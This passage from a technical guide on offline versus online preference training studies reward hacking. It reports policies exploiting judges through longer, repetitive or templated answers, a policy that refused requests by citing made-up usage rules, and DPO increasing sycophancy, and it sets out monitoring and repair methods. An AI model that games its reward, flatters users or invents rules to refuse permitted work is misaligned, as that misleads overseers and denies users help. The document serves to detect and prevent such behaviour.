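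Another measure from Mahmoud and colleagues needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

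### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

The numbers in this example are invented. Every 100 training steps, two judges, one of them independent, mark the policy's responses to the same 1,000 held-out prompts as acceptable or not. The team will stop training if the independent judge's score stays below its best for three checks in a row and the drop is too large to be chance.

| Step | Training judge | Independent judge | Gap | Average length in tokens | Share with the most common opening |
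|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 300 | 2% |
| 100 | 60% | 47% | 13 | 320 | 2% |
| 200 | 68% | 52% | 16 | 350 | 3% |
| 300 | 75% | 55% | 20 | 390 | 4% |
| 400 | 82% | 54% | 28 | 460 | 9% |
| 500 | 89% | 51% | 38 | 560 | 21% |
| 600 | 94% | 46% | 48 | 700 | 38% |

The gap doubles between steps 0 and 300 while the policy is improving, so a rule based on the gap alone could stop the run too early. With 1,000 prompts, chance can move the difference between two scores by about four points, so the one-point fall at step 400 is no reason to stop. At step 500 the fall is four points and a fifth of the responses share an opening, so the team should read a sample. At step 600 the fall is nine points, the third fall in a row, and the run stops.

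The team keeps the checkpoint from step 300 because step 400 scores about the same but produces longer, more repetitive responses. If the choice matters, people can compare steps 200, 300 and 400 on new prompts. A team that watched only the training judge would have kept step 600, which the independent judge rates below step 100.

*EvalStop* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which ends a run after several consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. On simulated training curves, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. False alarms are more likely on a plateau. When true quality isn't changing, four noisy scores will fall three times in a row in one case out of 24, so a run with frequent checks also needs a minimum drop before it stops. Early stopping has also helped in real training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a Llama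 2 policy whose training stopped when a detector signaled reward hacking did better in GPT-4's evaluation than one trained with a drift penalty.

### Why a related judge is a weak check

A second judge can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. The second judge should therefore come from a different company and model family than both the policy and the training judge.

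Unrelated models can learn the same error from the same labels. If two reward models are trained on labels from judge A, the length-biased judge in the earlier example, both will learn to prefer longer responses. As the policy's responses get longer, both models' scores will rise, and the gap between them may hardly change.

The scoring criteria can also be flawed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to its starting model. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized faults. At least one check should therefore measure overall quality without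 using the training criteria.

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. These ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, according to the standard formula for n equally correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At the same correlation, three judges provide as much information as about 2.1 independent ones, and no number of judges provides more than 4.8 would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across vendors and between two kinds of judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

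### What human review adds

People can notice patterns that nobody told a judge to look for, especially when they read many responses together. The policy that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator refused requests by citing a made-up usage rule, a different one to fit each request. Any one of these refusals can look reasonable, but they look absurd when read together. A judge that evaluates each response separately cannot detect the repetition.

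Reading 50 random responses at a minute each takes less than an hour. If a pattern occurs in 10% of responses, a sample of 50 has about an 89% chance of including at least three examples. Reviewers should also read some of the highest-scoring responses and some on which the judges disagree most, since exploits are likely to be more common there. A reviewer reading quickly could easily miss a maths solution that is right except for its final sum, like the one in Wang's experiments, so factual and technical answers need slower checks by people who know the subject.

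### Repairing a run

When a policy has learned to exploit the judge, the first step is usually to return to an earlier checkpoint, because the current weights already contain the exploit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), policies that had badly exploited one reward model often failed to recover when training continued with a newer one. The team also has to change the score or the judge, because the old judge would reward the same exploit again.

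Correcting the score suits faults that software can detect, such as a stock sentence. *IR³* (2026) splits the reward into a clean part and an exploited part. Training can then use only the clean part, subtract the exploited part, or keep the exploited part below a limit. For faults that are harder to define, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to search for a reward model's weaknesses and another to recognize responses that exploit them, using the reward model's internal activations. Correcting one fault may leave others uncorrected.

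Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the fault. At each step, it leaves a random part of every rubric out of the score, so a template that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. With about half the criteria left out, the 8B science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. On medical questions, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did slightly worse than changing nothing.

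Replacing the judge makes more sense when its errors are widespread. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with gpt-oss-120b it rose until the end of training. However, the stronger judge didn't solve the problem with the rubric. A replacement needs the same adversarial tests as the original judge, and its scores won't be comparable with the earlier ones.

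Retraining the judge on the policy's new outputs teaches it about the exploit while keeping what it already does well. The new labels must come from a source more reliable than the judge, such as people, a stronger judge or an answer checker. If the judge labels the new outputs itself, retraining will reinforce its mistake.

### Updating the judge alongside the policy

A team can keep retraining the judge throughout the run rather than wait for a fault. In *D2PO*, Singhal and colleagues periodically collected a small batch of trusted labels on the policy's latest responses and used them to update the reward model, which then labelled many more responses for the policy to learn from. In a task that rewarded the use of certain words, this method needed about 100 new trusted labels to match the quality that training on trusted labels alone reached with 300. The updated reward model's accuracy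 also stayed well above chance on new responses. Using the policy as its own judge worked worse on three of four tasks, perhaps because its noisy labels fed back into its later judgments. Most of these tasks were artificial, and an outside chat benchmark showed no consistent gain.

*Cooper* updates the judge at every step. The judge is a 1.5B reward model that takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's response as input. After the judge scores a group of responses, Hong and colleagues use an answer-checking program to find a correct one. A language model rewrites that response to end in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer is wrong. The judge then learns to score the correct version higher. The program misses many correct answers in unusual formats and recognized only 63% of correct responses in a test, but 96% of those it accepted were right, which makes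 it a reliable source of positive examples.

| Source of rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Answer-checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Judge updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training with the fixed judge ruined both policies, and updating the judge prevented this. Yet the judge's static accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7% during the updates, so a benchmark score would not have distinguished the updated judge from the one the policies could exploit.

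The method gained only about half a point over the answer-checking program alone. Because it depends on that program, it offers little help with creative writing or general chat, where no program can identify a good response. Continuous updates to the judge also make monitoring harder, since the policy's score can change when either the policy or the judge does. The independent judge should stay fixed so that its scores remain comparable.

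### Training in rounds

Round-based training combines features of offline and online training. The policy generates thousands of pairs of responses, a judge labels them all, and only then does training start. The trained policy generates the responses for the next round. The team can run every check it would use on a fixed dataset, including bias tests and a human audit, before a round's labels affect the policy. Some pipelines instead use each round's labels to train a reward model, which scores new responses online. In that case, the audit covers the reward model's training data but not the scores it gives later.

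Each round's new labels also improve coverage. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456 between a 7B and a 2B Gemma chat model, so labels on one model's responses may cover another's very poorly.

The semi-online refreshes of Lanchantin and colleagues are more frequent than rounds of thousands of pairs. With 32 prompts a step and one pair per prompt, a refresh every five steps produces 160 pairs. A person would need almost three hours to read them, and training would have to wait each time. A refresh every 100 steps produces 3,200 pairs. Auditing 1,000 of them takes about 17 hours, or 250 hours over the 15 refreshes in a 1,500-step run. Semi-online training with short intervals therefore leaves no time for an audit and needs the same monitoring as online training.

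Errors can compound across rounds if each round starts from the last policy and measures drift from it. Training to the optimum multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). After k rounds with the same judge, the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π₀ is the original policy. This is the result of a single round with the drift penalty cut to β/k. Judge B, which overrates one rare type of worthless response, shows the danger. At β = 1, that type makes up 2% of responses after one round. A second round has the same effect as halving β, and the share rises to 80%.

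An audit between the rounds would probably prevent this. Before the first round, a sample of 1,000 pairs would most likely contain no worthless responses. Before the second, it would contain about 40, and judge B would have labelled nearly all of them as better than ordinary responses. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the number of worthless responses should grow more slowly. An audit is still more likely to find an error after the policy has made it more common.

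Wolf and colleagues found that errors can also shrink over successive rounds. In each of four rounds, a 7B gold evaluator provided new labels for 1,000 instructions. These labels were used to train a smaller reward model, from which a 410-million-parameter policy learned online. The reward model matched the gold evaluator better each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and the policy still exploited some of the reward model's errors. The first round's policy ended with negative gold scores when it drifted far from its starting point, while the fourth round's policies kept positive scores at similar distances.

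Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of all of them. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most robust choice, although it gives up the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from the last checkpoint accumulated drift. These results depend on an error-free source of labels, since the gold evaluator both labelled the data and defined true quality. If the source is biased, the reward models will learn that bias more accurately with more rounds.

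### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Many pipelines train offline first and then online. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious offline stage leads to more reward hacking in the online stage. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β is more cautious. They then trained each policy online on maths problems, with three small reward models as the judge. A measure of total hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

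Three runs are too few to establish a trend. Even if β had no effect, three results would fall in this order one time in six, and the study reports no repeated runs. Higher β also strengthened the drift penalty during the online stage, so the design can't separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of the penalty.

The damage measure is unstable because it depends on the reward models' zero point, which is arbitrary. It divides the reward models' average score by its starting value, does the same for accuracy, and subtracts the second result from the first to get a gap. If a score starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.5, the first result rises by 500. If every score were ten points higher, the same change would raise it by only 0.05. In the lowest-β run, the gap swung to about −3 million. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning the judge's score had risen less than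 accuracy relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of hacking. The damage total counts only the positive gaps. Sahoo and colleagues give no accuracy figures that would show whether the policies got worse.

There is also little support for the proposed explanation that cautious training lowers the policy's entropy and so makes the policy easier to push towards the reward models' errors. Entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 in all three policies before the online stage, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly during that stage. The mathematical argument is also inconsistent. The paper states that entropy can't rise as β rises, but its proof concludes that entropy can't fall.

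Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three settings and one model family are too few to generalize from. Their study gives no good reason to choose a lower β before online training, and it doesn't show that a higher one is safe. A useful test would repeat each setting several times, keep the online penalty the same and report accuracy directly.

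## When to accept the lower ceiling of offline training

Offline training needs neither a live judge nor the monitoring that comes with one, but it usually produces a worse policy. Before choosing it, a team should find out how large the difference is and how much of it comes from better responses rather than the judge's mistakes.

### How large the gap is

Lanchantin and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in all three regimes. In one set of runs, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model judged answers to chat prompts, and in the other, a program checked the final answers to maths problems. The chat columns below are labelled by evaluator, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

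| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
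| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

The original paper appears to have swapped two of the chat headings, so the columns here follow its later table of the same runs.

Offline DPO improved every score, but its gain was only 24% of online DPO's on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, and between 44% and 56% on the other scores. Semi-online training came close to online training on most measures. Chat results were similar whether the generator was refreshed every 5 steps or every 10. On maths, refreshing it only every 100 steps still produced a score of 58.9 on Math500. Chat training became unstable at 100 steps, perhaps because the chat runs had only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them about every 32 steps.

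Semi-online training saves time but does much less to protect against the judge's errors. A 1,500-step run with a refresh every 10 steps still gives the policy 150 chances to adapt to what the judge rewards. Responses grew longer in both the semi-online and online chat runs.

### How much of the gap is real

That growth in length is one reason to doubt the chat results. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute it to the policy exploiting the reward model's bias toward long answers. In response, they kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted score, but that score came from the same reward model. AlpacaEval's length correction removes some of the remaining advantage of long answers, but it can't correct for other habits that the reward model and the evaluators both happen to score highly.

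The improvement is also suspiciously large. After online chat training, the 8B model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, scored 43.5. But the 8B model's score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500 and from 23.7 to 15.0 on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The paper reports no maths scores for the offline chat run, so it's unclear whether offline training would have avoided this loss.

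The comparison also gave the online runs far more judgments. The offline chat run had one fixed set of responses to its 1,000 prompts, and 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each would go through that set 48 times. The online run got new responses each time it returned to a prompt. A team with the same judging budget could have labelled responses to many more prompts for offline training, which might have narrowed the gap.

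The maths results are harder to dismiss, because a program that checks answers doesn't reward length or style. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath. The standard errors on NuminaMath were only 0.5 to 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead there. The 4.1-point lead on AMC23 was well within the noise. A difference in the DPO reference model could also have contributed. The online and semi-online maths runs updated it during training, which let the policy move further from its starting point, while the offline run kept the original.

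Some of the gap therefore seems real, at least on maths. Online training is probably better for chat too, but the 30-point difference on AlpacaEval is a poor estimate of how much difference users would notice.

### Why fresh responses help

An earlier comparison, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It used T5 models, an older family, and four preference datasets, with the same loss for online and offline training. A separate preference model served as the gold evaluator of quality. The online judge learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so online training used no additional human judgments.

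Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and a set of chatbot comparisons. The offline results pooled many training settings while the online runs used only one, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap. With both methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy drifted from its starting point. A team that trains offline therefore needs to evaluate several checkpoints and decide when to stop.

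Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Neither the coverage of the offline data nor the quality of its responses explained the gap by itself, and larger policies didn't close it. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two existing responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training improved most when it used responses close to what the starting policy would write. These were controlled experiments on public datasets, and the comparison didn't count the extra computation that online training needs.

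The survey by Zhao and colleagues points out that a language model writes one token at a time, and each token changes the text that the next one has to continue. If training teaches a policy to start its maths solutions in a new way, it may then make mistakes that no solution in the fixed dataset contains. Online training can correct those mistakes because they appear in the responses the judge labels. But training on responses from elsewhere can introduce methods that sampling from the policy alone would rarely produce.

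### The case for offline training

Offline training lets a team inspect and correct the labels before they affect the policy. This helps the team find wrong labels, but some problems don't show up in any label. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, DPO on data with no visible examples of sycophancy more than doubled the rate at which a model gave up correct answers. Blank and colleagues tried six other preference losses on the same data, and each raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Switching to another offline loss is therefore unlikely to help.

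Offline training uses a fixed dataset, so a team can change one thing, such as the value of β or a doubtful group of labels, and train again on otherwise identical data. In an online run, the same change alters every later response and the score the judge gives it. Repeating online runs is also expensive. *Olmo 3* tested several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, but found reinforcement learning too slow and expensive to test all the datasets and algorithms under consideration. It chose a data mixture on the 7B model and reused that mixture for the 32B model.

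Olmo 3's online training used far more computation than its offline training. The search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 graphics processors per run, so each run used at most about 1,150 processor-hours. After the first release, the team continued the 32B reasoning model's online run for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. Most of the online computation went into generating responses. Twenty machines generated text for the eight that trained the policy, and those eight spent three quarters of their time waiting.

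**Fewer judgments.** A team that stays offline can spend the judgments it saves on more prompts or on a slower and more careful judge.

Offline training reduces the policy's exposure to the judge's rare errors, because a fixed dataset contains only a few of the rare responses that a judge like judge B, from the earlier example, badly overrates. It doesn't protect against common errors, such as a preference for length, which the policy still learns in full.

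### How a policy can get worse without a live judge

An offline policy can also drift into responses that the dataset doesn't cover, where no label limits what it learns. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO and similar losses can't improve a policy where it is weak without making it worse where it already matches people's preferences.

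Suppose people prefer response A to response B two times out of three, and the policy already writes A twice as often as B. Hu and colleagues would call this policy optimal because its responses occur in proportion to people's preferences. DPO starts with a predicted preference of 50%, because the policy starts out identical to the reference model, and reduces its loss by raising that prediction to 67%. This requires the difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, to reach ln 2. At β = 1, the trained policy writes A four times as often as B. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the original ratio by 2¹⁰, so the policy writes A 2,048 times as often as B.

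This may suit a team that always wants the more popular answer, but it won't suit one that wants varied stories. Online DPO uses the same loss, so going online doesn't avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues propose a different offline loss, which scored 20.3% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO. Part of the lower ceiling may therefore come from DPO itself, and a better offline method could raise it.

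### When the risk is worth taking

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let g be the gain from offline training and G the gain from an online run that goes well. Let L be the loss when the policy exploits the judge and nobody notices, and p the probability of that happening. Online training has the higher expected quality if (1 − p)G − pL is greater than g, which means

$$p < \frac{G-g}{G+L}$$

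Offline maths training raised Math500 scores by 6.3 points, online maths training raised them by 11.3, and online chat training lowered them by 12.4. With these values, the online run is worth the risk if the chance of an unnoticed failure is below 5.0/23.7, or about 21%. This threshold is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different tasks and the formula treats offline training as safe.

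Now suppose the team keeps the offline policy as a fallback and has an independent evaluator that would catch the failure. A failed online run then leaves the team with a gain of g instead of a loss of L. Trying online training can't lower the expected quality, although it still takes computation and staff time. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the team could recognize a failed run.

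### What developers do, and the reasons they give

Olmo 3's models first learn by imitation, then go through offline DPO, and finish with online reinforcement learning. The developers say they chose this order for performance. They compared the possible combinations on the 7B reasoning model, using 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in those that included it.

| Training after imitation | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
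|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Offline DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

In Olmo 3's tests, offline DPO alone had a higher average than online training alone, so offline training doesn't always have the lower ceiling. The likely reason is that Olmo 3's chosen responses came from a much stronger model, whereas the offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues used the starting policy's own responses. The DPO model was also more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in several attempts, which gives later online training more correct answers to reinforce. However, the figures come from single runs, and longer online training might have reversed the result, since the 32B reasoning model was still improving when the developers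 later trained it for 2,300 steps.

In Olmo 3's online stage, a language model judges the general chat responses, sometimes with a reference answer, and programs check the rest. General chat makes up about 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning models and 29% for the chat models. When the developers trained only on instructions that a program could check, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Mixing in the other tasks, including judged chat, prevented this, and the developers suggest that the mixture may also reduce reward hacking.

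The online stage raised the 32B chat model's MATH score from 86.6 to 93.4 and its AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. The 7B chat model's AlpacaEval score fell less, from 43.3 to 40.9. A team that cared only about open-ended chat, and trusted AlpacaEval to measure it, would have kept the DPO checkpoint.

*OffSeeker* (2026) cites cost as the reason for training a research agent with offline DPO. After imitation training, the agent made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. Hu and colleagues, who research offline methods, add that offline training is simpler and may have lasting advantages for prototypes and teams with few resources.

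These stated reasons concern cost, simplicity and performance. Developers may also choose offline training to limit the ways a model can exploit the judge, though this is an inference from how the two regimes work. It's a sensible reason, but these sources offer little evidence that developers decide on that basis.

### A decision table

| Situation | Choice | Main reason | What would change the choice |
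|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check most answers | Offline first, then online or semi-online | The online gain also appears with checked answers | The checker accepts wrong answers that the policy could learn to write |
| Open-ended tasks, with a tested judge, an independent evaluator and human readers | Offline first, then a monitored online run | The team can detect a failure and return to the offline policy | Readers see no improvement over the offline policy |
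| Open-ended tasks, with one judge and no independent evaluator | Offline | Nobody could tell exploitation from improvement | The team finds a suitable second evaluator |
| The judge is too slow or expensive to run at every step | Offline, or rounds with an audit between them | Training doesn't have to wait for careful labels | A faster judge passes the same tests |
| The judge has a strong bias that the team can't correct | Neither for now | The policy would learn the bias in both regimes | Human labels or a different judge |
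| The policy rarely writes a good answer, but stronger models do | Offline on the stronger models' responses | Online training has few good answers to reinforce | The policy starts to produce good answers regularly |

### A small team with one judge

A team of three training an 8B model to answer customers' questions should train offline if it has 10,000 prompts, one judge and no independent evaluator. An online run of 1,500 steps, with 32 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, would need 192,000 scores. The judge might reward confident answers that are wrong, and its own score would be the only automatic measure of progress.

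The starting policy writes four responses to each prompt. The judge scores every response four times, for 160,000 scores, and the team averages each response's four scores to reduce random errors. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a pair. Because the same model wrote both, differences between models can't influence the labels, but the judge's biases can. The team therefore checks 500 random pairs by hand, which takes a little over eight hours at a minute each. If the judge is wrong on about 20% of pairs, this sample estimates its error rate to within 3.5 points. The team also compares the judge's errors on pairs where the longer response won with those where the shorter one did.

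The three people, not the judge, should decide whether training worked. They compare 200 pairs of answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which. If the trained policy wins 60% of them, its true win rate is probably between 53% and 67%, so training has helped. The test can't separate two DPO runs that win 60% and 64%, so the team should keep the one that drifted less from the starting model.

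An independent evaluator may be cheap to obtain later. Comparing the policy with its starting model on 500 prompts at each of 15 checkpoints would take 7,500 comparisons, or 15,000 if each pair is judged in both orders. Even 15,000 is less than a tenth of the scores the online run needs. A capable model from another company could make these comparisons. Strong evaluators can be fooled too, so the team would still have to read some of the responses before trusting an online run.

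### A laboratory with checkable tasks and human reviewers

A laboratory that trains a general assistant on maths, code and chat has more to gain from online training, because programs can check most of the maths and code, and reviewers can read the chat responses. The laboratory should start with offline DPO, using responses from several stronger models, and save the resulting model as a fallback.

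The next decision is how to combine the checked and judged tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues tested several orders with online DPO:

| Online training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat after maths erased the maths gains, while training on both together kept nearly all of them. The AlpacaEval scores are harder to compare because the runs used different numbers of chat prompts. The laboratory should mix the tasks throughout the online stage, or at least not end with a stage in which the judge provides all the rewards.

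Before the run starts, the laboratory should also decide how much chat quality it would give up for better maths, since Olmo 3's 32B chat model lost ten points on AlpacaEval while its maths improved. Reviewers can compare 400 chat answers from the online policy with answers from the offline fallback, which measures the win rate to within about five points. If the online policy wins only 40%, its chat answers have almost certainly become worse, and the laboratory could return to an earlier online checkpoint and change the mixture. If the reviewers find that the policy has learned to exploit the judge, the laboratory could drop the judged prompts, continue online training only on tasks that a program can check, and test chat quality at every checkpoint.
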